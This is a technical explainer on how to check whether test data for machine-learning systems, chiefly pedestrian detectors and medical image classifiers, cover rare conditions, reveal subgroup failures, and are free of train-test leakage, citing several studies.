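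Developers can keep two test sets, a random sample of operation to estimate the overall error rate and a targeted collection to test rare conditions. They can also pool the cases and reweight them if they record each case's combination of conditions and how they obtained it. For example, searching for cases with wheelchair users in the rain doesn't show how often cars encounter them. If nobody records which cases came from the search, a later analyst may mistake their share of the dataset for their share of traffic.

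### Counts and pairs

The most direct way to measure coverage is to count the independent cases for each combination of operating conditions and put the counts in a table, where gaps are easy to see. For numerical inputs, such as distance and speed, Ashmore and colleagues suggest comparing sample density in crowded and sparse regions and searching for large regions that contain no samples.

Counts work only for factors that somebody has listed and labelled. The list above has no row for clothing, so the images for every combination could contain only people in light jackets, and a detector that misses people in dark clothes would still pass. Adding clothing to the list would close this gap, but someone would then have to label it in every image.

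Even without clothing, five factors with four levels each make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and 300 encounters for each would come to 307,200. Testers of conventional software often cover every pair of levels rather than every combination, because many faults appear when just one or two factors are at particular levels. Five factors form 10 pairs of factors, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, such as fog with an unlit night, which makes 160 pairs of levels in total. Each test case covers 10 of them, so testers need at least 16 cases, and 16 are enough if they are chosen so that no pair repeats. Collecting 300 encounters for each of those 16 combinations takes 4,800 encounters, and every pair then occurs 300 times.

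This saves many tests but leaves 1,008 combinations untested. The 16 chosen combinations include only a quarter of the 640 possible triples of conditions, so the test may well lack wheelchair users on unlit roads in the rain. A learned detector may have failures that occur only when three or more conditions are combined.

The percentage of pairs covered can also be misleading. A fleet that has covered every pair except the 16 that involve snow can report 90% pair coverage, although a quarter of all combinations are missing. The list of missing pairs is more useful than the percentage.

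### Distances and learned features

Developers who have a sample of data from operation can compare its distribution with that of the dataset and express the difference as one number. Abbaspour and colleagues mention the Jensen–Shannon divergence, among other measures. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, and on its usual scale it ranges from zero for identical distributions to one for distributions that do not overlap.

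A small distance between the test data and operating conditions does not make a test set safe to rely on. The earlier test set with 1% rare cases instead of 10% badly understated the miss rate, yet its Jensen–Shannon divergence from operation is only 0.03. A test set with 1% red cars instead of 10% would have the same divergence, though that shortfall probably wouldn't matter.

Comparing one factor at a time can miss a gap in the data. Suppose half of all driving happens at night and half in the rain, independently of each other. A dataset made up equally of dry nights and rainy days has the same shares of night and rain as operation, so both distances are zero. Yet it contains no rainy nights, which make up a quarter of all driving. Comparing combinations of factors would reveal the gap, but developers would again need a list of factors and enough cases of each combination. They would also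 need the sample from operation, which they may not have before release.

Another approach does not use the list. A neural network turns each image into a string of numbers, called an embedding, and images that the network treats as similar get similar numbers. Engineers can look for regions of the embedding space that contain operational images but no test images. They can also measure neuron coverage, the share of the network's units that at least one test image activates.

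Checking coverage over raw pixel values would be hopeless. A greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 values, and the number of possible images has more than 157,000 digits. Nearly all of these images are noise that no camera will ever record, so an empty region of pixel space is little evidence of a gap in the data. Ashmore and colleagues expect operational inputs to fill only a much smaller surface within that space, and nobody knows the shape of that surface.

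The embedding reduces this problem, but it reflects only differences the network has learned to detect. If the network cannot distinguish a person in dark clothes from an empty road, it may place both in the same area, and that area will look well covered. A map made by the detector under test is therefore least reliable where the detector is weakest. Features from a different network may help, unless that network was trained on data with the same gaps. When engineers find an empty area, they still have to look at the images around it to work out what is missing.

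### Trials on aviation data

Between 2022 and 2024, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tried out many such methods on real applications in a project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Their conclusions are not EASA's official position. *MLEAP*, the project's May 2024 summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, describes three applications.

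| Application | Input | Aim | Result of the data checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic control | Recorded speech | At most 10% of words wrong, whatever the noise, accent or speed | Embeddings gave no helpful results |
| Inspecting aircraft for damage | Photographs of dents and lightning strikes | 95% accuracy | Usable results, but only with expert analysis |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance for drones | A few numbers, such as distance, angles and speeds | Reproduce existing lookup tables | Usable results, but only with expert analysis |

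EASA's full report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), describes a review of more than 80 publications and tools that identified over fifteen factors affecting how complete and representative a dataset needs to be, such as the intended behaviour and the required level of performance. The team then tested methods on small datasets to check that each one worked, on larger datasets they knew well enough to judge whether the results were right, and finally on aviation data. The report covers seven approaches at this last stage, including off-the-shelf tools, measures based on entropy (how evenly the data spread over their possible values), neuron coverage and a risk-based method. It also includes plain counts, such as speaking time by gender for pilots and controllers.

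Galibert and colleagues dismissed few methods and called the results encouraging. They found most of the methods helpful for organizing an assessment, but none sufficient by itself. Most were built for other purposes and did not directly measure completeness or representativeness. The team had hoped to isolate the influencing factors one by one, but no method could isolate even a few. The results remained "fuzzy" and needed rigorous expert analysis. An engineer who uses these methods therefore gets clues about where to look, but must still argue separately that the data are sufficient.

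The three applications also differ in how well engineers can define full coverage. For ACAS Xu, the lookup tables contain every input the network has to reproduce, so engineers can check the training data against a finite list, but no such table exists for photographs of dents. Galibert and colleagues recommend using the operating conditions to specify data in advance, and the trained model's behaviour to find what the specification left out.

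### Borrowing a list of factors

A team can also look for factors outside its own experience by using an ontology, which describes the kinds of things in a field and how they relate, for example that a fire engine is a fire vehicle and has a ladder. In *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) built two ontologies for a detector of emergency vehicles. For the first, they took the main kinds of vehicle from KBpedia, a public database that combines seven others, and added finer ones from Wikipedia. It includes vehicles that a team might easily forget, such as ambulances for organ recovery. No database covered image quality, so they compiled the second from research papers, with entries for blur, contrast, illumination, resolution and how much of an object is hidden.

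They then stored every image's labels in a queryable form and counted the images for each entry. They found an unintended imbalance. They had planned 84 images for each of six vehicle groups, but 103 images contained medical vehicles and 93 contained fire vehicles, because some images showed more than one kind.

To test whether gaps in the data matter, they trained three detectors on 504 images each. One dataset had no gaps, one had no tow trucks and one had no haze.

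| Test | Full dataset | Dataset with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tow trucks identified | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Hazy images labelled correctly | 10 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

The tow-truck result was almost inevitable, because a detector cannot learn the name "tow truck" without an example labelled that way. The difference for haze could be chance, and even the full dataset had only 20 hazy images. Overall scores would not have reliably revealed that hazy images were missing. The detector trained without them had higher precision (the share of its detections that are correct) than the one trained on the full dataset, 0.74 against 0.41, though it found fewer of the vehicles.

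Vonderhaar and colleagues created both gaps themselves, at entries the ontologies already contained. The experiment shows that queries can find a gap in a listed factor, but it could not test whether the list was complete. The image ontology had no entries for rain or snow, which the researchers suggest adding, so a dataset without any rainy images would have passed. They also aimed for equal shares of all six groups because the real shares vary from place to place, so a dataset that passes may not be representative.

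### The open-world objection

Critics can object that no list of operating conditions will ever be complete, because roads are open to anyone and a car may meet a person in a carnival costume or a kind of scooter that did not exist when the engineers wrote their requirements. A claim of full coverage would then mean only that the data cover the listed conditions. In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues called measuring completeness over the operating conditions an open challenge, and the aviation trials five years later did not produce a method for doing so.

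The usual reply is that engineers don't need to name every operating condition if they can show that the unnamed ones are rare. One way to do this is to collect data at random. Suppose reviewers sort 10,000 independent encounters from ordinary driving into kinds, adding a new kind whenever nothing fits. If 20 kinds turn up exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%, by the standard Good–Turing estimate. Even if the detector missed all such encounters, they would add only about 0.2 percentage points to its miss rate.

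This works only if ordinary driving during collection resembles later operation and the reviewers notice what is new. It also conflicts with efficient collection. Abbaspour and colleagues describe planning routes so that the fleet meets all its data requirements in the fewest kilometres. Such a plan fills listed gaps quickly, but the sample is no longer random and is less likely to include unexpected conditions, so developers also need to include some undirected driving.

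A small remainder can still matter for a large fleet. If each car meets 50 pedestrians a day, a remainder of 0.2% means that each car has a new kind of encounter about every ten days. A fleet of ten thousand cars would have about a thousand a day. The estimate puts a bound on how often such encounters happen, but not on how much harm each one does.

Monitoring after release can further reduce the remaining gaps in coverage. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest tracking signals that need no labels, such as falling confidence or a growing distance between live images and the reference data, and checking labelled samples later. Engineers can then add a data requirement for each new kind of encounter and update the dataset to meet it. However, tracking confidence won't reveal the error when a detector confidently mistakes a person for background. Heyn and colleagues add that without a measure of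 variety, engineers struggle to specify which recordings a monitor should keep. Engineers also learn of a new condition through monitoring only after a vehicle has met it, possibly with people in its path.

The reply is therefore convincing for surprises common enough to turn up during data collection, or mild enough to do little harm when first encountered. For rare and severe ones, engineers have to restrict where the system operates or give it a safe response to unfamiliar input. Ashmore and colleagues argue that a system should detect when an input falls in the middle of a large region without training data. A car could do this for heavy snow, which it can measure and compare with the list, but it has no such check for a factor that is not on the list.

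## Failures that average scores hide

A detector can meet its target on average while failing badly in one slice of the data. This can happen even when the test set covers every listed condition in the same proportions as operation, so that its average miss rate is a sound estimate of the miss rate on the road without reweighting.

### What a passing average allows

Let m be the highest average miss rate that the requirement allows, and p the share of pedestrians in a slice. Misses in the slice raise the average only in proportion to p, so if the detector finds everyone else, it can miss up to m/p of the slice and still pass. With a limit of 2%, it can miss 40% of a slice that makes up 5% of pedestrians, or everyone in a slice that makes up 2% or less. Real detectors also miss people outside the slice, which leaves room for fewer misses within it. If the detector misses 1% of the people outside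 the 5% slice, it can still miss 21% of those in it and pass.

More test cases make the average score more precise, but the model can still fail just as badly on a subgroup. Statistical guarantees about a model's confidence can also fail for a subgroup if they hold only on average. If the data label which cases belong to the subgroup, engineers can calculate its miss rate separately and set a limit on that rate. But few pedestrian datasets label age, sex or skin tone, so someone usually has to add those labels first.

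### Children, women and skin tone

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this for 8,311 images from four widely used test sets, three recorded in European cities and one in the United States. Two people independently labelled pedestrians' gender and whether they were children or adults, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements, giving 16,070 gender labels and 20,115 age labels. The 3,513 skin-tone labels came from the American set, because the European images showed few people with dark skin. The researchers then compared the miss rates of eight pretrained detectors, four made for objects in general and four for pedestrians. The table gives averages over the eight detectors, taken from the latest version of the paper.

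| Comparison | Miss rates, all images | Gap | Gap by day | Gap at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 43.9% and 23.8% | 20.1 points | 22.5 points | 25.5 points |
| Women and men | 21.5% and 20.3% | 1.2 points | 0.1 points | 3.4 points |
| Dark and light skin | 29.7% and 30.2% | −0.4 points | −0.2 points | −3.2 points |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children, so the combined miss rate is about 24.3%, only about half a percentage point above the rate for adults. A developer who looked only at the combined rate would have no reason to suspect a problem with children.

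Even the gap between two groups can mislead when it is averaged over day and night. The gap in miss rates between children and adults was smaller over all images than in either the daytime or the night-time images, because a larger share of the adults than of the children appeared at night. The detectors missed more people of every kind at night, which raised the adults' overall miss rate. By day the detectors missed women and men at almost the same rate, but at night six of the eight missed women significantly more often.

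Small slices of test data can also make a gap seem to disappear. In rain, the average gap in miss rates between children and adults was 21.6 points, slightly larger than in dry weather, but three of the four pedestrian detectors no longer showed a significant difference. Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias. However, the miss rates for children in rain are all multiples of 5%, which implies that the test included only about 20 children, too few to establish any but the largest differences.

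Children may be harder to detect because they take up less of the image. Engineers can check this by comparing children and adults who appear equally tall in the image. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) uses a similar control to study whether differences between pedestrian poses persist at the same image height. The problem would be just as dangerous if size explained it. If detection depended only on image height, a detector that first recognizes a 1.70 m adult at 60 m would first recognize a 1.10 m child at 39 m, leaving about a third less room to brake.

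The result for children has been stable. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that detectors did clearly worse on them, and Li and colleagues later reported a gap of 19.67 points in their first version and 20.14 in the latest. The result for skin tone changed between those versions. The first reported that detectors missed people with dark skin 7.52 points more often than people with light skin, but the latest reports that they missed them 0.44 points less often, a difference that is not statistically significant.

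The figures for the four pedestrian detectors stayed the same, so the change comes from the four general ones, three of which now use a different backbone (the part that extracts image features). By subtraction, these four went from missing people with dark skin about 13 points more often to missing them 2.5 points less often. The first result therefore depended heavily on which model versions the researchers tested. The new average also combines opposite tendencies, since the pedestrian detectors miss people with dark skin 1.6 points more often on average. No single pedestrian detector's gap is statistically significant, but with only 789 dark-skinned pedestrians in the data, a real gap of three points could easily go undetected.

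These results don't establish how commercial vehicles perform. The researchers tested publicly available models on single camera images, whereas a vehicle may combine several sensors and follow a person over many frames. They also counted a pedestrian as missed if the detector's box overlapped the correct one by half or less, although a car might still brake for a badly placed box. On the other hand, they left out pedestrians less than 50 pixels tall and those more than slightly hidden, which probably made the test easier than detecting pedestrians on a real street. A manufacturer would have to test its own system to learn whether it misses children more often than adults, and the consistent result across research models is a good reason to require that test.

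### Bias in the decision to stop

A car that detects all pedestrians equally well can still treat them differently. Some developers use language models, or vision-language models that also accept images, to guide a car's decisions. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, tested whether such models stop equally often for different pedestrians. They took 3,157 written descriptions of real scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, added personal characteristics to each, and asked the models whether the car should stop. The rest of the scene stayed the same, so a difference in the answers comes from the added words.

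Qwen-3, a small model with 8 billion parameters, stopped in 92% of scenes when the description gave no gender, but in only 61% when the pedestrian was described as female and 10% when described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of pedestrians described as having any other disability. For GPT-4o, most differences were not significant, and some of the significant ones were only half a percentage point. These models were several generations old by 2026, but the results show that the decision-making model can produce such gaps even if perception is perfect.

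Images are harder to test because two photographs rarely differ only in the pedestrian. Yoldas and colleagues therefore had each vision-language model predict the pedestrian's characteristics and compared its stopping decisions across those predictions. The results show that a model stops less often for people it classifies as belonging to a group, but those people may not actually belong to it. The overall stopping rates are more worrying. The median ranged from 30% for the best model to 1% for the worst, even though the researchers included only scenes in which the model had classified the pedestrian as wanting to cross and the car as needing to stop.

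### Slices without labels

Test data often lack labels for the subgroup on which a model fails. For example, a dataset may label a skin lesion only as malignant, whether the cancer is common or rare. Suppose a model detects 96% of 950 malignant lesions of common kinds but only 40% of 50 lesions of a rare kind. Its overall detection rate is 93.2%, and testers cannot calculate the rate for the rare kind because the data don't identify those lesions.

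Researchers call this hidden stratification. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied it in *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (2020), and later work on unlabelled subsets of medical data builds on their study.

Even basic labels are scarce in medicine. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of FDA-approved AI devices in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with results by age. The available labels may also describe the wrong property. A chest X-ray model may perform differently on women and men because tubes and other medical devices are more common in one group's images.

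### Searching for unknown slices

Slice discovery looks for groups of cases where a model does poorly, without anyone having to name the groups first. An algorithm groups cases that have similar embeddings from a separate network and that the model under test handled in similar ways. People then describe what the cases in each group have in common, for example "X-rays with a pacemaker". Finally, they measure the model's error rate on cases from the group that were not used to find it.

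In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) adapted a method called Domino, which groups cases by their embeddings, the model's predictions and the correct labels. Using both predictions and labels lets Domino separate right answers from wrong ones. Their version leaves out the labels so that a hospital can also sort new, unlabelled cases. A setting controls how much the predictions count relative to the embeddings. Raising it widened the performance gaps between groups, but eventually the cases in a group had little in common, so they chose a value just below that point.

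The study first tested slice discovery on X-rays with two added artificial marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. Each mark appeared more often on images with the disease, so the model learned to rely on it. An analysis based on only one mark missed much larger performance gaps that the other caused. Slice discovery had no information about either mark but still found groups of images that revealed those gaps.

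In tests of a model that detects enlarged hearts on real X-rays, slice discovery repeatedly found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups reached about 90%. Splitting the same images by patient data such as age and sex revealed no group that weak. For a model tested on a collection of skin lesions, the method found a group of 738 with 5% accuracy. Since 721 of these were benign, the model must have called nearly all of them malignant. The group made up about 1% of the test set, so it had little effect on overall accuracy.

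Their 2026 study uses the same collection of 223,228 chest X-rays but examines more kinds of error. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across 15 discovered groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded data. The table shows two of the discovered groups. Sensitivity is the share of enlarged hearts that the model detects, and specificity is the share of cases without an enlarged heart that it correctly identifies.

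| Group | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Mostly positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Heavier patients, mostly men | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The group with the lowest accuracy is less informative than it looks. The method uses the model's predictions to form groups, so it can group together the cases that the model calls positive, and such a group will almost automatically have high sensitivity and low specificity. The group of heavier patients may matter more for safety, because the model misses about nine in ten of their enlarged hearts even though its accuracy for them is above average. Grouping by prediction may contribute to this result too, since it can collect cases that the model calls negative. The group also contains few enlarged hearts, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from near zero to about 0.2. Bissoto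 and colleagues suggest having doctors assess such patients directly.

The groups were hard to describe. Some had no clear link to any recorded property, and two groups with similar descriptions differed by 24 points in sensitivity. The choice of embedding also affects which groups the search finds. None of the 15 groups was linked to lung disease when the embedding came from a network trained on general images, but four were when it came from one trained on biomedical images. Neither set of groups is the true division of the data, so developers can reasonably run the search with several embeddings.

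The CAPRA method starts with named properties, so the groups it compares are explainable. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) train models to infer missing information, such as a patient's age group or the image quality, from the image itself. They correct these inferences using a small set with real labels, then compare the main model's errors across the inferred groups. The largest gap in accuracy was 18.2 points between age groups in retinal images, and 50.3 points between lesions on different parts of the body in skin images.

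Developers can also use the inferred groups in training to improve accuracy on the worst group. Adding CAPRA to five training methods on three datasets raised worst-group accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons and accuracy averaged over the disease classes in 11. The best worst-group accuracy on skin lesions was still only 49.4%, up from 39.1%. On chest X-rays, adding CAPRA made the strongest method worse on both measures.

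CAPRA's groups are easier to understand than those from an open-ended search, but CAPRA can find failures only along the properties its developers chose. *Beyond Metadata* also warns that the inferred properties are not the real ones. If the model guesses a person's age wrongly, that person ends up in the wrong group.

### False alarms from many slices

The more slices testers examine, the more will look bad by chance. Suppose ten yes-or-no conditions divide the test data into 1,024 slices of 50 pedestrians each, and the detector has a 5% chance of missing any given pedestrian. About three slices will then show a miss rate of 16% or more, although the detector is no worse on them than on the others. If testers collect 50 new cases for each of these slices, the measured rates will probably fall back toward 5%.

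Comparing only the best and worst groups exaggerates differences for the same reason. If 15 groups of 300 cases each all have a true accuracy of 90%, the gap between the highest and lowest measured accuracy will still average about six points. The 31-point gap that Bissoto and colleagues found is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps might be. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) reports that one model's accuracy gap grew from 8.1 to 11.2 points when patients were divided into six skin-tone groups instead of three. The finer groups may have revealed a real difference that the wider ones hid, but the increase by itself is weak evidence of this, because splitting three equal groups into six would roughly double a gap caused by chance alone.

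The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted chance of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. Bissoto and colleagues applied it, and they used separate data to find the groups and to measure their performance. After the correction, 11 of their 15 groups still differed significantly in accuracy from the remaining images.

With many small slices, this protection would cause testers to overlook most of the real problems. To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 1,024 slices below 5%, they could flag a slice only if the detector missed at least 11 of its 50 pedestrians. A slice with a true miss rate of 15%, three times the normal rate, would reach that threshold only about 12% of the time.

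Testers can do better by first flagging slices with at least eight misses, then collecting 300 new cases for each flagged slice. The first step catches a slice with a true miss rate of 15% about half the time and adds about three false alarms. In the new cases, a miss rate of 15% would produce about 45 misses and a rate of 5% about 15, so the two would be easy to tell apart. Only a few slices need new data, but testers may struggle to find 300 more cases of a rare combination.

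### Choosing which cases to inspect

People can inspect only a limited number of images by hand, so they have to choose which ones. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes choosing them by risk. In the Risk-Informed Slice Coverage protocol (RISC), a language model suggests dangerous conditions and an engineer reviews them. In the trial, six conditions remained that a computer could recognize from simple signals. It identified night, blur and glare from the image itself, and small pedestrians, crowds and people close to vehicles from the boxes the detector drew. Each condition has a weight, such as 0.23 for people close to vehicles and 0.05 for blur, and an image's risk score is the sum of the weights of the conditions identified in it.

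Hüger took 1,000 frames from a public driving dataset and selected the 200 with the highest scores. Of these, 98.5% had a "critical failure", compared with 34.0% of a random sample of 200. Most of this difference comes from how the metric works, so it doesn't show that the selection yields almost three times as many discoveries for the same work.

A frame counts as a critical failure only if the detector misses at least one pedestrian in it and the frame belongs to at least one of the six slices. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 belonged to no slice and so could never count. A random sample could therefore be expected to score at most 36.6%, and it scored 34.0%. If that sample was typical, the detector missed at least one pedestrian in about 93% of the frames that could count. Choosing any 200 frames from the six slices, without ranking them, would probably have scored above 90% too.

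Failures were this common because the detector performed very poorly on these images. Hüger used the smallest version of YOLOv8 on reduced images, and it missed 95.5% of pedestrians in the random sample and 87.3% in the selected frames. Although the miss rate per pedestrian was lower in the selected frames, they contained more people, which made at least one miss per frame more likely. In the slice with small pedestrians, 166 frames contained 2,210 people, or about 13 per frame, so at least one miss per frame was almost certain.

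The slice labels also contribute to the lower miss rate, because the detector under test supplies the labels for small pedestrians, crowds and people close to vehicles. If it misses everyone in a clear daytime frame, the frame gets none of these labels and scores zero, so RISC can overlook the detector's most complete failures. Hüger acknowledges that the labels and the detector may share errors, and says the results measure how productive an inspection is, not how well the detector performs. Labels from a different detector or from human annotators would reduce this problem, and a fairer comparison would count misses in every frame.

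Selection also cannot make up for missing data. Only two frames in the pool (0.2%) showed night scenes. RISC selected both, but two frames cannot support any claim about driving at night. It selected none of the three frames with glare. In such cases, Hüger's rule is to report the result with a statement that the slice has too little evidence. Developers can adopt this rule whatever they think of the selection method, and it would stop readers from taking the 98.5% as evidence about conditions the data hardly contain.

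### Total harm, a minimum for each group, or equal error rates

Even when testers know the miss rate for every slice, they can disagree about which system is best. They might prefer the one with the fewest misses overall, the one with the lowest miss rate in its worst group, or the one with the most equal error rates across groups. In the pedestrian study by Li and colleagues, a different one of the eight detectors ranks first on each criterion.

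| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.8% | 21.4 points |
| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.9% | 20.8 points |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 38.1% | 12.7 points |

Cascade RCNN misses the fewest people overall. Faster RCNN misses the fewest children, but only about three fewer than Cascade RCNN, so chance could reverse that order. CSP has the smallest gap in miss rate between children and adults only because it misses so many adults, and it also misses almost twice as many children as the other two.

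The case for equal error rates is that nobody should face more danger from a car because of their age, sex or skin tone. Li and colleagues adopt this view of fairness and note that it is closely connected to US anti-discrimination law. However, a detector's error rates can become more equal because it gets worse for everyone, as CSP shows, and a detector that missed every pedestrian would have the same error rate for every group.

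People who want equal rates must also decide which errors to equalize. The chest X-ray model detected 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients, compared with 47% in all patients. But among patients without an enlarged heart, it raised false alarms for 11% of Black patients, compared with 6% overall. Lowering the threshold for everyone else might equalize the rates of missed cases, but it would produce more false alarms.

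Minimizing total harm gives every injury the same weight, whoever suffers it, but it can leave a small group in great danger for the benefit of a large one. Suppose that 3% of pedestrians are children, and a change in training would lower the miss rate for children from 12% to 6% but raise it for adults from 2% to 3%. Among 100,000 pedestrians, the detector would miss 180 fewer children and 970 more adults. Developers who want the fewest misses would reject the change, while those who want to protect the worst-off group would accept it. If a missed child led to more than 5.4 times as much harm as a missed adult, the change would also reduce total harm, and both sides could accept it. Crash data could help settle that part of the dispute. The rest is about whether slightly lowering the risk for many people justifies leaving a few at high risk.

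Setting a maximum miss rate for every slice keeps a safety claim valid even if engineers have misjudged how often each condition occurs. If the detector's miss rate stays below 2% in each slice, its average stays below 2% for any mix of cases. However, someone has to choose the slices. Finer slices will usually reveal a higher maximum miss rate, and the smallest contain too few cases to show that any limit holds. CAPRA's worst-group score leaves out groups below a minimum size, which keeps the score stable but excludes the people about whom there is least evidence.

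A safety argument works best with a limit on total harm and a separate limit for each slice that engineers can identify and test. The total limit also covers people outside those slices, and the slice limits prevent developers from trading a child's safety for a slightly better average. Equal error rates across slices cannot replace either limit, but a large gap between them is a reason to look for a cause, such as too few children in the training data. If a system cannot meet the limit for some slice, such as unlit roads at night, developers have to improve the system or exclude that condition from its use.

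## Test results distorted by leaked data and wrong labels

A measured miss rate is unreliable if the detector was trained on the test cases or if the labels don't show where the pedestrians were. Both problems can occur in a test set that covers every condition in the right proportions, so neither coverage checks nor reweighting will reveal them.

### How test data reach the model

Leakage occurs when information from the test data influences how a model is trained or selected. In perception systems for cars, the usual cause is a random split of video frames. A camera recording 30 frames a second takes a picture every 33 milliseconds, and a car at 50 km/h moves less than half a metre in that time. If developers pool the frames from all their drives and randomly assign 70% to training and 30% to testing, there is only a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that both neighbours of a test frame are also in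 the test set. The other 91% of test frames have a near copy in the training set, so the detector can score well by remembering specific scenes, such as a particular woman at a bus stop.

Developers can prevent this by assigning each drive entirely to the training set or the validation set, but drives in different sets may still cover the same street. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined this overlap for systems that draw a map of lanes and road edges from camera images. About 80% of validation samples in the public dataset nuScenes lay within 5 m of a training sample, as did about 45% in Argoverse 2. When the researchers divided the data so that the two sets shared almost no locations, some methods lost more than 45 points of mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many objects a system finds with how many of its detections are correct.

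Whether a street shared between training and test data counts as leakage depends on the task. A mapping system can memorize lane markings because they stay in place, but cars and pedestrians change between visits. The same study therefore considers the original splits fair for detecting moving objects.

In medicine, the equivalent mistake is to split data by image instead of by patient. An MRI scan contains many slices of the same brain. *D-LeDe* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Yagis and colleagues in which splitting by slice inflated test accuracy by 40–55% on smaller datasets and 20–45% on larger ones.

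| Split by | No longer on both sides | Possibly still on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | The identical image | Nearly identical neighbours |
| Drive | Neighbouring frames | Streets and buildings |
| City | Streets and buildings | Cameras, recording habits |
| Patient | Images of one person | Scanners, local procedures |
| Hospital | Local scanners and procedures | National habits, makes of scanner |

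Engineers should split their data to match the claim they want to make. If they want to sell a car in new cities, they need to keep whole cities out of the training data. This gives them fewer independent observations. nuScenes contains 1,000 drives but only two cities, so holding one back shows how a model performs in only one new city.

Test data can also influence a model without any test images entering the training data, when a team uses one test set to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of a detector all have a true miss rate of 10%, and the team tests each on the same 1,000 pedestrians and keeps the best. If the versions' errors are independent, the lowest measured miss rate will average about 8.2%, or about 7.6% with 100 versions. Real versions share many errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. Only new test data would bring the estimate back to 10%.

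Researchers in other fields have had the same problem. Babu and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Kapoor and Narayanan, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, when they link leakage to published results that others cannot reproduce.

### How far leakage inflates a detector's score

Babu and colleagues leaked data on purpose to measure the effect. They used Cirrus, a set of 6,285 driving images in seven sequences from different places. They first trained the detector YOLOv7 on five sequences and tested it on the other two. Then they replaced some of the training images with copies of a random 10% of the test images, keeping the training set the same size, and trained again. They continued in steps of 10% and repeated each step ten times. The table gives averages for some of the steps.

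| Test images copied into training | mAP | Objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.486 | 53% |
| 10% | 0.595 | 44% |
| 50% | 0.760 | 32% |
| 100% | 0.835 | 20% |

In the first step, the detector's miss rate fell by 9 percentage points. It would have fallen by only about 5 if the detector had found every object in the copied images but improved on no others. The copies must therefore also have helped with test images that had not been copied, presumably because these came from the same two drives. Splitting frames at random has this effect throughout the test set. Part of the gain may come from real learning about those two roads, but the gain is not evidence of how well the detector works on other roads.

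### Finding leakage

Babu and colleagues turned the experiment into a detection method, D-LeDe. To check a suspect split, an engineer deliberately leaks 10% and then 20% of the test images into training. If mAP rises by more than 5% relative to the previous step each time, the split was probably clean. If it hardly rises, the training set probably already contained similar images. Babu and colleagues tested the method on KITTI, a widely used set of German driving images, with the first 5,231 labelled images for training and the remaining 2,250 for testing. The mAP was 0.852 and rose by only 0.5% and then 1.2%, which indicates leakage under D-LeDe.

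That verdict was right, but the method needs more testing before anyone relies on it. The 5% threshold comes from one dataset and one detector. A detector that scores 0.96 without leakage cannot improve by more than 4.2%, so D-LeDe would report leakage in every split on which a detector does that well. A simpler check gave more convincing evidence about KITTI. The researchers computed a perceptual hash for each image, a short code that changes little when the image changes little, and compared the codes. They found 851 pairs of training and test images with identical codes in KITTI and none in Cirrus. One pair is images 17 and 6,279, so cutting the numbered list in two evidently does not keep similar scenes together.

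Babu, Staron and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Train-Test Data Leakage in Automotive Image Datasets*, later checked the official splits of six driving datasets. About 25% of KITTI's test images had an almost identical training image, compared with 5% for ZOD and almost none for the other four datasets. A split without near copies can still leak data, because two cars that drive down a street in opposite directions record the same place in images that look nothing alike.

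An engineer gave that example in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of ten people at one carmaker. They came from two teams, one working on cameras inside the cabin and the other on the view outside. Two designed systems, six built models or prepared data, and two verified the results. All six who built models or prepared data had encountered leakage, some only in academic projects, and most blamed the way the data was split. One had pooled images from different vehicles and split them randomly, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. Another blamed constant re-splitting, which leaves no valid test set. After four random 70/30 splits, a frame in the fifth test set has less than a 1% chance of never having been in a training set, which matters if the team keeps building on earlier models.

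To prevent leakage, these engineers split data by time and location, group recordings by GPS position, and compare image embeddings. Some also become suspicious when a score looks too good. One noticed a leak because the model did well on scenarios for which the team had little data. This check works only if someone expects a poor score, so a moderate leak may go unnoticed if it raises a weak detector's score to the level the team hoped for.

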